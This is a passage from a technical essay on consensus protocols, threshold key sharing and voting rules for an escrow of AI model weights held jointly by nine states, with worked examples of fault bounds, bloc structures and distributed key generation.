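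Suppose one state issues an order and the other eight must all end up with the same version. In a simple procedure, the issuer sends a signed order in the first round and everyone forwards it in the second. A state that has seen exactly one version follows it, and a state that has seen none or two suspends access. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes how a dishonest issuer can defeat this procedure. It sends nothing in the first round and gives a release order to only two states in the second. Those two have no time to forward it, so they release the weights while the others suspend access.

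*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by requiring more signatures as time passes. Each state adds its signature to an order before forwarding it. An order that arrives in round k counts only if k different states have signed it, including the issuer. If at most f states are dishonest, the procedure lasts f + 1 rounds. An order that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from an honest state that has already forwarded it to everyone. If an order arrives earlier, an honest state that receives it still has time to forward it.

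The honest states therefore reach the same conclusion no matter how many others are dishonest. Each state forwards only the first two versions it receives, because two are enough to prove that the issuer cheated. This keeps the number of messages roughly proportional to n², whereas earlier methods needed exponentially many. A journal article, *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, followed in 1983.

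The procedure can be slow because each round must be long enough for the slowest message to arrive. With four dishonest states it takes five rounds, or 150 days if each round lasts 30 days. Dolev and Strong prove that no protocol that tolerates f faulty members can guarantee a result in f or fewer rounds, even if the faulty members only fail to pass messages on. Randomised protocols can keep the average number of rounds from growing with f, but the one in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* takes ten rounds on average even in the easier case it considers, so it would not save time for nine states.

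Each of the nine states can send its own preference to the others in this way. The honest states then hold identical lists and follow the majority. If the honest states outnumber the dishonest ones and all want the same thing, they get it, so n ≥ 2f+1 is enough.

No protocol can do better. Suppose four of eight states are honest and want release, while the other four are dishonest but behave exactly like honest states that want suspension. Validity requires the honest four to release. If the roles are reversed, so that only the four favouring suspension are honest, validity requires them to suspend. When all eight are honest, each group sees what it would see if the other group were dishonest, so one group releases and the other suspends.

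An outside data centre needs a majority of the holders to be honest even to learn the result of a single broadcast. If it was offline during the vote, it cannot check whether a signed order reached the holders in time, because a signature does not prove when a message arrived. If at most four of nine holders are dishonest, the data centre can follow whatever result five of them report.

### Why the bound rises again without signatures

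If messages arrive on time but carry no signatures, agreement again needs n ≥ 3f+1, so nine states can tolerate only two dishonest members. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short proof of this bound, which *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents as a thought experiment.

Suppose a protocol lets three states, A, B and C, cope with one dishonest member when A issues an order. Make two copies of each state and connect them in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. Each copy sits next to one copy of each of the other two states, so it cannot distinguish the ring from an ordinary group of three. The first A orders release and the second orders suspension.

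Everything that the first A and the B beside it receive from the other four copies could come from a single dishonest C running those copies, so B must obey A and release. Likewise, the C beside the second A must suspend, because a dishonest B could be running the other four copies. But this B and this C are also neighbours, and a dishonest A could be running the other four copies, so they must make the same decision. This contradicts the previous two results.

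This argument fails when orders are signed, because a dishonest C would need A's private key to sign the false order in A's name. According to Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, signatures provide this benefit only if the parties already have a public-key infrastructure, meaning that everyone knows which public key belongs to whom. The founders should therefore exchange public keys when they sign the treaty. If somebody later learns to forge the signatures, nine states can again tolerate only two dishonest members, even if communications work perfectly.

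Decentralized Thoughts notes another way around the proof, which is to make it too hard for an attacker to imitate so many participants. Bitcoin does this by requiring computing work, but governments can exchange keys far more easily.

### Why a vote may never finish without a time limit

If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol is certain to finish when even one participant may stop, because the others cannot tell a stopped participant from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Their proof holds even if every participant is honest and the network eventually delivers every message.

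The proof first shows that preferences alone cannot always settle the outcome. Sets of preferences for nine states can be listed from all favouring suspension to all favouring release, with one state's preference changing at each step. If each set led to a fixed outcome, two neighbouring sets would lead to opposite outcomes. If the one state whose preference differs between them sends no messages, the other eight must still decide, but they cannot tell the two sets apart. The same message delays would therefore lead them to the same decision in both cases, so at least one of the sets can lead to either outcome, depending on delays and on which state, if any, stops.

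The proof then shows that delays can keep the outcome open. Suppose the outcome depended on which of two messages arrived first. If they went to different states, their order would make no difference, since each state would end up with the same information either way. If they went to the same state, only that state would know the order, and it might stop before telling anyone. The other eight would then have to reach the same decision whichever message came first. Some sequence of delays can therefore always avoid the decisive step, and it can continue for ever.

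Fischer and colleagues say that every such protocol has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one delayed participant can hold up everyone else. They also give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of participants are working at the start and none of them stops partway through. A state that leaves during a vote is therefore harder to handle than one that never joined.

The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* explains that designers can, in practice, make the chance of an endless vote arbitrarily small. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) lists randomised protocols that need n ≥ 3f+1 and finish in a constant number of rounds on average. Under partial synchrony, a deterministic protocol will finish once messages start arriving promptly.

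| When messages arrive | Signatures | Condition for agreement | Dishonest states tolerated among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a known deadline | Yes | n ≥ 2f+1 | 4 |
| By a known deadline | No | n ≥ 3f+1 | 2 |
| Promptly, but only after an unknown time | With or without | n ≥ 3f+1 | 2 |
| Eventually, with no limit on delay | With or without | n ≥ 3f+1, using randomisation | 2 |

### What a 30-day rule assumes

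A treaty might say that a state which does not answer within 30 days has abstained. Such a rule treats a late message as a choice to stay silent. Dwork and colleagues reject the same kind of rule for computer networks. If the designer sets too short a limit, all the participants could soon count as faulty, and a protocol does not guarantee that faulty participants agree.

Suppose nine honest states use Dolev and Strong's procedure with two 30-day rounds, enough to tolerate one dishonest member. A state issues a release order on day 1, but a communications failure separates it and four others from the remaining four until day 70. The first five see one valid order and release the weights on day 60. The other four have seen no order, so they suspend access. When the order reaches them on day 70, the rules require them to reject it as late.

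A longer deadline makes this less likely but delays every decision. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) considers protocols that expect messages on time but still give some protection when they are late. The three-group argument used earlier for partial synchrony limits what such a protocol can do. If it withstands T dishonest states when messages are on time and U when they are late, then

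2T + U < n.

This limit has the same form as the earlier one on liveness and safety, 2L + S < n, because a protocol that finishes on time despite T silent states will also decide without T states that are merely cut off. With nine states, a protocol that withstands four dishonest states when messages are on time cannot withstand any when messages are late. One that withstands three when messages are on time can withstand at most two when they are late, which is a more sensible target for governments that cannot rely on their communications in a crisis.

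### When a crisis splits nine states five and four

Suppose a crisis cuts all communications between five holders and the other four. All nine are honest, but one side wants to release the weights and the other wants to suspend access. Each side's options depend on whether the treaty calculates the required number of votes from all nine members or only from those present.

If silence counts as abstention and the quorum shrinks with attendance, a five-of-nine rule becomes "more than half of those present" and a six-of-nine rule becomes "two thirds of those present".

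| Rule | Side with five states | Side with four states |
|---|---|---|
| Five of all nine | Can decide if unanimous | Cannot decide |
| Six of all nine | Cannot decide | Cannot decide |
| More than half of those present | Needs three votes | Needs three votes |
| Two thirds of those present | Needs four votes | Needs three votes |

As in the earlier cable failure, either shrinking rule lets both sides pass valid orders even though no state signs twice. With a fixed quorum, at most one side can pass a valid order.

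The fixed five-vote rule is still fragile, because one dishonest state on the larger side could use a private link to the smaller side to sign both orders and make both valid.

The number of key shares needed to open the weights stays the same however many states attend. With a 6-of-9 key, the larger side could pass a release order under a rule that lowers the number of votes needed when fewer states attend, but it would be one share short of opening the file. With a 5-of-9 key, it could open the file while the smaller side believed access was suspended. Orders to data centres that already run the model need no key shares, so centres on the two sides could follow opposite instructions with either key.

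Some blockchains gradually reduce the influence of absent members. Ethereum's "inactivity leak" shrinks the stake of participants that stop voting until the active ones hold a large enough majority of the remaining stake. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) describes the leak as a heuristic with no formal specification and unclear guarantees.

An escrow could copy the idea by taking away a tenth of an absent state's original voting weight each month. Under a two-thirds rule, the side with five states could decide after four months, when the four absent states have a combined weight of 2.4 and the five present ones hold 5 of the remaining 7.4. The side with four states could decide after six months, when it holds 4 of the remaining 6. Both sides could then act separately, so the rule is safe only if the founders are sure that any split will end within six months.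 A fixed minimum of five votes would prevent both sides from acting, because the smaller side could never reach it.

### Records that nobody can show in two versions

States can tolerate more dishonest members without relying on deadlines if they make equivocation impossible. One method is to give each state a tamper-resistant signing device with an attested append-only log. The device numbers every statement it signs and cannot reuse a number or delete an entry. If state 5 signs "release" as entry 12, it cannot also sign "suspend" as entry 12.

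A dishonest state could still sign "suspend" as entry 13 and show entries 12 and 13 to different partners, so recipients must refuse entry 13 until they have seen entry 12. When a new leader asks how a state voted, the state must also produce its complete log so that it cannot hide an earlier vote. A dishonest state can then refuse to answer but cannot give two partners different histories.

Two quorums now need only one state in common, even if that state is dishonest, because its device prevents it from supporting two contradictory orders. The overlap condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1, and with q = n − f this gives n ≥ 2f+1. Dwork and colleagues give the same bound for participants that follow the protocol but may fail to send or receive messages. Nine states could tolerate four dishonest members with a five-signature rule.

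The states must then trust whoever designs, makes and inspects the devices. A government that keeps one on its own territory may have years to open it and copy its signing key. Under a five-signature rule, one copied key is enough to make two contradictory orders valid. The founders could keep a six-signature rule so that an attacker would need to defeat three devices, but the vote would then work with at most three states silent instead of four.

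A shared public register can serve the same purpose. Each order takes effect only when it appears there, and the first order with a given number prevails. This works only if everyone sees the same register. A single operator could show one version to some states and another to the rest, or shut the register down. Readers can detect different versions by comparing what they see, but a communications failure may prevent them from comparing in time.

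If several organisations run the register, they have to agree on its contents, so the limits on dishonest members apply to them. Little changes if the nine holders run it themselves. If an outside group runs it, the holders need to trust enough of that group's members instead. If the network splits, any holder that cannot reach the register must also stop acting on orders, because a newer order may have appeared.

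### Proving that a state signed twice

When prevention fails, signatures can still show who was responsible. Anyone who holds two valid but contradictory orders can identify at least 2q − n states that signed both. This evidence does not depend on when the messages arrived or whether the accuser is honest. Lewis-Pye and colleagues note that suitable protocols can provide such proof even if all but two participants are dishonest.

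The treaty has to define the offence carefully, because in a protocol such as PBFT an honest state may vote for one proposal under one leader and, if that fails, for a different proposal under the next. Only signing two different final orders with the same number should count as proof of guilt. A state could also claim somebody stole its key, so the treaty should make each government responsible for whatever its key signs until it reports a theft.

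### Identifying states that stall

Proving that a state failed to send a message is harder, because the message may only be late. Lewis-Pye and colleagues ask when the remaining participants can identify those responsible for a stalled vote. They assume that at most a fraction x of the periods in any sufficiently long interval have late messages. For protocols that tolerate the usual numbers of faults under partial synchrony, they prove that identification is possible if and only if x < 1/2 and f < n/2.

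A vote that needs seven of nine signatures illustrates their method. Suppose four states are dishonest and three of them stay silent each month, taking turns. Over a year, messages arrive on time in seven months and late in five. Each month, every state publishes a list of the states that failed to respond.

In a month when messages arrive on time, the five honest states all list the three silent ones and never list one another. Only the four dishonest states could list an honest one, and four is not a majority of nine, so no honest state appears on a majority of the lists. In the other five months, honest states may appear on a majority of the lists because their messages were late.

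A rule that convicts any state listed by a majority in at least seven of the twelve months would be safe, because a majority cannot list an honest state that often. But the rule might convict nobody, because the seven months with timely messages produce only 21 majority accusations. If the four stallers share these evenly, each receives about five.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues therefore first discard months whose accusations don't fit the pattern. In this example, a month counts only if a majority accused at least three states and the month shares at least two accused states with each of six other months. The seven months with timely messages all qualify, because any two groups of three among the four stallers share at least two members. A month with late messages can qualify only if it shares at least two accused states with a month of timely messages, so at least two of the states accused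 that month must be stallers.

If all twelve months qualify, the stallers receive at least 21 + 10 = 31 accusations, an average of almost eight each. At least one of them must therefore be accused in more than half the months, while an honest state can be accused in at most five. The example assumes an honest leader every month. The actual protocol groups several randomly chosen leaders into each period, so nearly every period includes an honest one.

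The full method can usually identify more than one staller. If four of nine states are dishonest, the formula of Lewis-Pye and colleagues gives at least three if messages are late in less than a third of the periods, and at least two if the proportion is higher but below half.

The first limit exists because, if four honest states could assemble a proof of fault against the other five of the nine, four dishonest states could assemble the same proof against five honest ones. The second exists because, if messages are late at least half the time, delays can make an honest state look as guilty as one that is stalling.

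The five–four split shows how the method fails when its timing assumption is false. If the split lasts seven months of the year, the five states on one side will list the other four every month and, because five is a majority, convict them even though they are innocent. Proof of stalling is therefore much weaker than proof of double signing. Automatic exclusion may be reasonable for a state that signs two final orders, but a state accused of stalling should have a chance to show that its communications failed. Even a correct finding doesn't establish motive, since the method treats a state whose equipment has broken down like one that refuses to vote.

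### Tracing leaked key shares

States that secretly pool their key shares may leave no evidence. They sign no order, and the key they rebuild is the same whichever shares they used. Traceable secret sharing is designed for a narrower case, in which fewer than m holders leak their shares to someone who still needs more to rebuild the key. It lets an investigator who obtains the leaked material identify at least one leaker.

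The earlier two-of-three example shows how this can work. The shares were 11, 2 and 6 (modulo 13), and the secret was 7. Suppose holder 1 sells a program that contains its share. The program accepts one other share and returns the secret. An investigator with holder 3's share submits 6 and gets 7, then submits the false value 7 and gets 0. If the program had contained holder 2's share, the second answer would have been 5. The investigator can therefore identify holder 1 as the leaker without inspecting the program's code.

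This would not convince a court. Holder 3's share and the secret together determine the whole line, so the investigator could have calculated holder 1's share and written the program to frame holder 1. Anyone who has seen enough shares at an authorised opening could do the same. To provide proof, a traceable scheme must add something to each share that nobody but its holder can calculate, preferably not even the dealer.

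Tracing also requires investigators to obtain the program and test it repeatedly, and tracing fails if the program detects the tests and stops responding. An intelligence service that receives shares in secret is unlikely to offer its software for inspection.

If m or more holders collude, they can open the file themselves and hand over the key or the weights instead of selling such a program. Neither the key nor the weights would reveal whose shares they used. The holders could also rebuild the key by secure multiparty computation, without showing their shares to one another, so a participant who later confessed would have little evidence against the others. Traceability may deter a single official from selling a share, but it does not justify a lower m.

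## Blocs of states that fail together

The limits so far depend only on how many states are faulty. A 6-of-9 key resists five colluders whether they are close allies or have nothing in common. But governments may not fail independently. The five Anglophone states among the nine founders share intelligence, so a spy in one agency might reach the key shares of all five. A dispute that makes one of them withdraw might also lead the others to withdraw.

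Malkhi and Reiter raised the same objection about computers. An attacker may capture several servers at once if the servers are close together or share an administrator, and a single flaw may expose every server with the same hardware and software. They therefore listed the groups of servers that might fail together, instead of assuming that any f servers might fail. They assumed that all the faulty servers belong to one group on the list, though nobody knows in advance which one. They call each group a fail-prone set. In an escrow, a fail-prone set is a bloc of holders that may fail or collude together.

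The usual assumption is the special case in which the list contains every possible group of f holders. But a list can also include one large group of allies and leave out all other groups of that size.

### Replacing the counts with blocs

The remaining holders should be able to open an escrow when any one bloc is absent, but no bloc should be able to open it alone. No rule can meet both requirements if two blocs, X and Y, together contain every holder. If X is absent, all the remaining states belong to Y, so the members of Y must be able to open the weights by themselves. They could then do so at any other time too, which violates the second requirement.

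If no two blocs together include all the states holding the weights, the states can allow any group that includes every state outside some bloc to open them. When one bloc is absent, the remaining states can then still open the weights. No bloc can open them alone, because if bloc Y could, it would include every state outside some bloc X, and X and Y together would include all the states, contradicting the assumption.

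Voting needs a stricter condition, that no three blocs together include all the holders. Suppose blocs X, Y and Z do. The vote must work without X and also without Y, so some quorum has no members from X and some quorum has none from Y. Any state in both quorums is outside X and Y, so it belongs to Z. If the members of Z are dishonest, they can sign conflicting orders, allowing one quorum to approve "release" while the other approves "suspend".

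If no three blocs together include every holder, the states can define each quorum as all the holders outside one bloc. The quorum that excludes bloc X and the quorum that excludes bloc Y then share every holder outside both blocs. These shared holders cannot all belong to a third bloc Z, because X, Y and Z would then include every holder. The overlap therefore contains at least one honest state, whichever bloc is dishonest.

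The familiar bounds follow from listing every group of f holders as a bloc. Three such blocs can cover all n holders exactly when n ≤ 3f, so voting needs n ≥ 3f+1. Two can cover them exactly when n ≤ 2f, so opening needs n ≥ 2f+1. For unsigned records, Malkhi and Reiter require that no four blocs cover the holders, which gives n ≥ 4f+1.

No protocol can avoid the three-bloc condition if messages may be delayed by an unknown amount. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's proof divides the states into groups A, B and C, and it also works if these groups are three blocs that together include every holder.

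Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, found matching conditions for parties that compute a joint result without revealing their data. If corrupt parties follow the protocol but pool what they learn, perfect security is possible exactly when no two corruptible groups together include all the parties. If corrupt parties may also break the protocol, it is possible exactly when no three do. According to Hirt and Tschudi (2013), the two-group condition is enough even when corrupt parties break the protocol, provided the parties accept a very small chance of failure or rely on cryptography.

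Founders can also keep one list of groups that may go silent and another of groups that may equivocate. In the proof above, X and Y only have to stay silent, while Z has to sign both orders. A vote is therefore possible if no two groups from the first list and one from the second together include every holder. If the groups are defined only by size, each silent group has b + a members and the equivocating group has b + d, which gives the earlier bound n ≥ 3b + d + 2a + 1.

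### Three blocs that can share a key

Suppose the founders in Forethought's plan list three blocs: the five Anglophone states, Germany with the Netherlands, and Japan with South Korea. This grouping is an illustration, not a prediction of how these governments would behave.

No plain threshold works for this list. The threshold must be more than five to stop the Anglophone states from opening the weights alone, but at most four to let the other states open them without the Anglophone bloc.

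The two-bloc condition still holds, because the two largest blocs contain only seven of the nine states. The founders could therefore require the shares of any two whole blocs. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* notes that secret sharing can follow any rule about who may recover the secret, not only a threshold. Here the dealer could split the key 2-of-3, with one part for each bloc, and then split each part among that bloc's members so that all of them are needed to rebuild it.

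This rule tolerates the failure of any one bloc but works poorly when absences are spread across blocs. If Germany and Japan are both absent, only the Anglophone bloc is complete, so seven willing states cannot open the weights. The founders could instead give every member a full copy of its bloc's part, but then Germany and Japan could open the weights by themselves.

Giving some states extra shares works better. Suppose each Anglophone state holds one share, each of the other four holds two, and any seven of the 13 shares open the weights. The Anglophone states have five shares together and each pair has four, so no bloc can open the weights alone. If the Anglophone states withdraw, the other four can still open them with their eight shares.

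| Rule | Fewest states that can open | Fewest absences that can cause a lockout | Stops any bloc acting alone | Survives the absence of any bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 shares | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| 6 of 9 shares | 6 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Any two whole blocs | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 of 13 shares | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The 7-of-13 rule is at least as good as the whole-bloc rule in every column and needs only Shamir's ordinary scheme. Its disadvantage is that four states, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Canada, can open the weights. Any rule that survives the loss of the Anglophone bloc must let the remaining four states open the weights, so it cannot also require two thirds of the founders.

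### When one state holds many shares

A state with several shares is itself a bloc, because it can leak or withhold all of them at once. If it holds w of n shares, the threshold must be above w to stop it from opening the weights alone, and at most n − w so that the others can open them without it. A threshold can meet both conditions only if the state holds less than half the shares.

This matters if the founders want key shares to match voting power. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and the rest to other countries and investors. If only the founders held key shares, in proportion to their equity, the United States would have 52 of every 67 shares, or about 78%, and could open the weights alone under a two-thirds threshold.

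A smaller weight for the United States could enforce its veto without giving it sole control. Suppose it holds four shares, each of the other eight founders holds one, and any nine of the twelve shares open the model weights. The other founders have only eight shares between them, so opening the weights requires the United States and at least five of them.

But the United States could then cause a lockout by itself. The founders would have to choose between giving a state a key that enforces its veto and making sure that state cannot cut off the other members.

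### Why nine states can vote like three

The three illustrative blocs cover all nine states, so the founders cannot hold a reliable vote if any one bloc may be wholly dishonest. The vote has to work when one bloc is silent, so two blocs must be enough to approve an order. Suppose the Anglophone states sign "release", Japan and South Korea sign "suspend", and Germany and the Netherlands sign both. If messages between the two honest blocs are late, each of them sees two blocs supporting its own order and acts on it.

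The nine states have in effect become three parties, and three parties cannot tolerate one dishonest member when messages may be late. Adding any number of states to the existing blocs would not help.

A fourth independent bloc would solve the problem, even if it consisted of one state. An order would need signatures from every state in three of the four blocs. Any two sets of three blocs share at least two blocs, and at most one of these is dishonest. The founders would need a fifth bloc if orders were unsigned.

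The founders might also find that one of their blocs includes a state that would act independently. If New Zealand would do so rather than follow the other Anglophone states, for example, the original nine would already form four blocs. Evidence about how governments would behave can therefore be as useful as adding another member.

With only three blocs, the founders could still vote safely if they signed their orders and every message arrived by a known deadline, because agreement then requires only that no two blocs include all the holders. They could also vote safely without deadlines if whole blocs might withdraw but at most one state would equivocate. Any two blocs contain at most seven states, and adding one equivocator brings the total to at most eight, so at least one honest state always remains in the overlap.

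Writing such a list into a treaty is awkward because it names allies as possible conspirators. An attacker could also learn from it which combinations of states the escrow cannot withstand. Malkhi and Reiter considered hiding the list from a system's users for this reason, but users must then rely on the most common answer, which requires more holders. Founders could agree on unequal shares without publishing the reasons, although an attacker could still work out which groups can open or block the escrow.

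General lists have also had little practical use. In *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, Cachin and Tackmann (2019) observe that researchers had modelled them but nobody had put them into practice. Hirt and Maurer showed that, for some lists, the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of parties. This matters less for nine states, which can form only 512 groups, including the empty one.

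### Letting each state choose whom it fears

The founders may not agree on a single list of blocs. Japan might worry that the Anglophone states will act together, while Canada might consider this absurd and worry about another bloc. Cachin and Tackmann, building on work by Damgård and colleagues, let each party keep its own list and wait for its own quorums. This approach is called asymmetric trust.

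Suitable quorums exist only if the lists are compatible. A group on Japan's list, a group on Canada's list, and a third group contained in some group on each list must never together include all the holders. The same must hold for every other pair of states. If all the states have the same list, this becomes the three-bloc condition.

In the nine-state example, suppose each Anglophone state lists the German–Dutch pair and the Japanese–Korean pair as separate blocs, and the other four states list only the Anglophone bloc. An Anglophone state and a non-Anglophone state then have no listed group in common, and one group from each of their lists covers at most seven states together. Two states on the same side list at most five states together. The lists are therefore compatible. If all nine states shared one list of the same three blocs, they could not hold a vote.

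Even compatible lists do not guarantee agreement, because an honest state may have listed the wrong blocs. In *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) describe earlier protocols that work only if there is a "guild", a group of honest parties whose lists all allow for the actual failures and which contains a quorum for each of its members. They prove that whenever a guild exists, the parties could have used one shared list instead without making anyone worse off.

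An alternative to relying on guilds is to measure how far each honest party can depend on others, which is called its depth. Every honest party has a depth of at least 0. It has depth 1 if one of its quorums contains only honest parties, and depth 2 if one of its quorums contains only parties of depth 1 or more. Agreement is impossible if no party has a depth above 1.

Suppose Germany and the Netherlands become dishonest. The Anglophone states allowed for this, and they still have an honest quorum of themselves, Japan and South Korea. But Japan and South Korea allowed only for the Anglophone bloc to fail, so their one quorum consists of the four states outside that bloc. That quorum includes the dishonest pair, so Japan and South Korea have depth 0. The Anglophone states then have only depth 1, and agreement is impossible.

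Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry all the way down* that separate lists never extend the set of failures under which agreement is possible. They convert separate lists into shared quorums by adding to each quorum, for every member, one of that member's own quorums. The shared quorums work whenever at least one party has depth 2 or more.

In the nine-state example, the conversion leaves a vote among the four non-Anglophone states, which must all agree. The vote still works if any of the Anglophone states fail, but not if any of the four do. The separate lists had the same limitation, but it was much harder to see.

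Separate lists do help with a simpler task called consistent broadcast, which requires only depth 1. One state issues an order, and no two states of sufficient depth accept different versions of it. But if the issuer is dishonest, some states may accept the order while others never accept any version. This might be enough for a notice, but it isn't enough for a decision that every state must carry out.

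These results apply to networks with unlimited delays and no digital signatures. They also show that states cannot simply put their own lists into an ordinary protocol. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues tried this in *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025), using a standard three-round procedure that gives all honest parties a large set of values in common. With separate lists, the procedure could fail to produce that set, so they had to design a new one with additional messages.

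Two large cryptocurrency networks, the XRP Ledger (built by Ripple) and Stellar, let participants choose whom to trust. According to Cachin and Tackmann, early work on Ripple suggested that any two participants' lists of trusted participants needed to overlap by at least 20%. Later analyses raised this to more than 40% and then to at least 90%, and one of them showed that the protocol could stall unless all the lists were identical.

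Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, point out that parties need compatible lists before they can reach agreement, but choosing compatible lists requires agreement. They report that companies and communities around both networks now publish recommended lists. This solves the coordination problem, but the result resembles a centralised system with one shared list.

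One solution is to classify participants by attributes such as location and operating system. Each participant chooses the attribute it thinks best predicts joint failures, and any combination of choices is compatible. For an escrow, the attributes might be a state's alliances and the make of device that stores its share. But an attribute is useful only if it has at least four values, and the construction needs one participant for each combination of values. Two useful attributes would therefore require at least 16 states.

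A shared list is more practical for nine founders. If they are willing to disclose which blocs they fear, they can compare their lists during negotiations and look for a rule that withstands every bloc on any list. If no rule does, they will know before they deposit the weights.

### Turning counts into probabilities

Designers who work from a list of blocs plan for the failures on the list and ignore all others, however likely they are. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that designers should instead calculate the probability that a protocol will work. They consider every combination of working and faulty machines, check whether the protocol would be safe and live in each, and add up the probabilities of the combinations where it would be both.

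Their results for PBFT, which uses two rounds of voting, assume that each machine independently has a 1% chance of being faulty.

| Machines | Votes needed | Chance of being safe | Chance of being live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

Adding a fifth machine to a group of four makes a safety failure about 60 times less likely and a loss of liveness only about 1.7 times more likely, although both groups tolerate one fault by the usual count. Five machines are also safer than seven, because each quorum is a larger share of the group.

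Frank and colleagues also study Raft, a protocol for machines that may crash but never send false messages. A group of three machines with a 1% failure rate works 99.97% of the time, as does a group of nine with an 8% failure rate. Adding holders can therefore make up for less reliable ones, if they fail independently.

The same method applies to opening an escrow. Suppose each of nine states is absent one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that none is absent is 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. The chance that exactly one is absent is also 38.7%, while the chance is 17.2% for two and 4.5% for three. A 6-of-9 key works with up to three states absent, so an authorised opening succeeds 99.2% of the time. With a 7-of-9 key it succeeds 94.7% of the time, and with a 9-of-9 key only 38.7%.

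If there is also a 5% chance that the five Anglophone states withdraw together, the success rate of a 6-of-9 key falls to 0.95 × 99.2%, or 94.2%, because the remaining four states cannot open it. The table compares the rules, assuming that every share submitted is genuine.

| Rule | Success with independent absences | Success with a 5% chance of joint withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 shares | 99.9% | 94.9% |
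| 6 of 9 shares | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 7 of 9 shares | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| 9 of 9 shares | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Any two whole blocs | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| 7 of 13 shares | 99.8% | 98.1% |

Under the 6-of-9 rule, joint withdrawal now causes about six in seven lockouts. Lowering the threshold to five barely helps, because the four remaining states are still one share short. The 7-of-13 rule does much better, since those four can open the weights if all are present. The whole-bloc rule also still works after the withdrawal, but it fails far more often overall because one absent state makes its bloc incomplete.

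The figures of one in ten and 5% are invented, and real ones would change over time. Frank and colleagues note that failure rates change as hardware ages and, where trust is at issue, with the geopolitical context. Their tables assume constant, independent failure rates, but they stress that real failures are often correlated and describe modelling correlated failures as an open problem. In an escrow, shared equipment could also cause correlated failures, since a flaw in one make of storage device could expose the shares of states with no political ties.

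### Whether treachery can have a probability

Frank and colleagues suggest that the same approach could cover trust. A designer might assign a low probability of failure to a partner with a long-standing contract and a higher one to members from an enemy state. This would at least make the founders' assumptions explicit.

Evidence for the numbers is hard to find. Data-centre operators can measure failures across large fleets of machines. Frank and colleagues cite an annual failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults and about 0.01% for processors at Google that silently compute wrong results. There is no comparable record of governments betraying a shared key, and a successful betrayal might never be discovered.

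Assuming independence can also make treachery look almost impossible. If each of nine states independently had a 1% chance of leaking its share, the probability of six or more doing so would be about one in 12 billion. Suppose instead that the five Anglophone states have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking together, while each of the other four still has a 1% chance. If the five leak, only one more share is needed, so the probability rises to about one in 25,000, almost half a million times higher. This estimate depends mainly on the bloc's one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, which nobody can measure.

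Treachery also differs from accidental failure because conspirators respond to the rules. The chance that a storm cuts communications does not depend on the threshold, but a government that needs six shares will keep recruiting until it has them. It can choose the weakest partners and wait for a favourable moment. Raising the threshold may therefore change how conspirators behave as well as how many are needed.

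Founders should use probabilities mainly for absences, where records of communications failures and treaty withdrawals offer some guidance. For treachery, they can list the blocs they want to withstand and reject any rule that fails against one of them. They can then compare the remaining rules by how often an authorised opening would succeed.

If the founders still disagree about the threshold, they can put figures into the earlier comparison of harms. If absences are independent, raising the threshold from six shares to seven causes lockouts in an additional 4.5% of attempted openings. Requiring a seventh share prevents a leak only if exactly six states collude. If the founders put the chance of that at one in a thousand for each time they would need to open the weights, the higher threshold is justified only if a leak would be more than about 45 times as harmful as a lockout.

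## Creating shares, replacing holders and changing the threshold

The dealer who splits the key could secretly keep a copy, and the states have no way to check. Das, Yurek and colleagues, in *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation* (2022), point out that corrupting a trusted dealer breaks the entire system. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a spy who bribed the dealer could get the key without stealing the six shares otherwise needed.

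### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The states can do without a dealer by using distributed key generation. Every holder picks a random number and splits it among all the holders, and the key is the sum of those numbers. The table shows this for three holders and a threshold of two, again using only remainders after division by 13.

| Holder | Its secret line | Sends to holder 1 | Sends to holder 2 | Sends to holder 3 |
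|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5x | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 + 9x | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 + 3x | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 7 + 4x | 11 | 2 | 6 |

Each holder adds up the numbers it received and the one it kept. The totals are 11, 2 and 6, the same shares of the key 7 that a dealer handed out in the earlier example. This time nobody has seen the key. Holder 1 knows its own contribution, 3, but not the other holders' contributions, 6 and 11.

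The holders also publish Feldman's commitments to their lines, so each recipient can check its numbers and complain if one is wrong. The holders leave out any contributor that cannot answer a complaint. Bacho, Collins and colleagues show in *Network-Agnostic Security Comes (Almost) for Free in DKG and MPC* that, in this simple version, attackers who have seen the other commitments can influence the key by choosing which contributions stay in. In a better version, the holders first publish commitments that reveal nothing, and publish Feldman's only after they have fixed the list of contributors.

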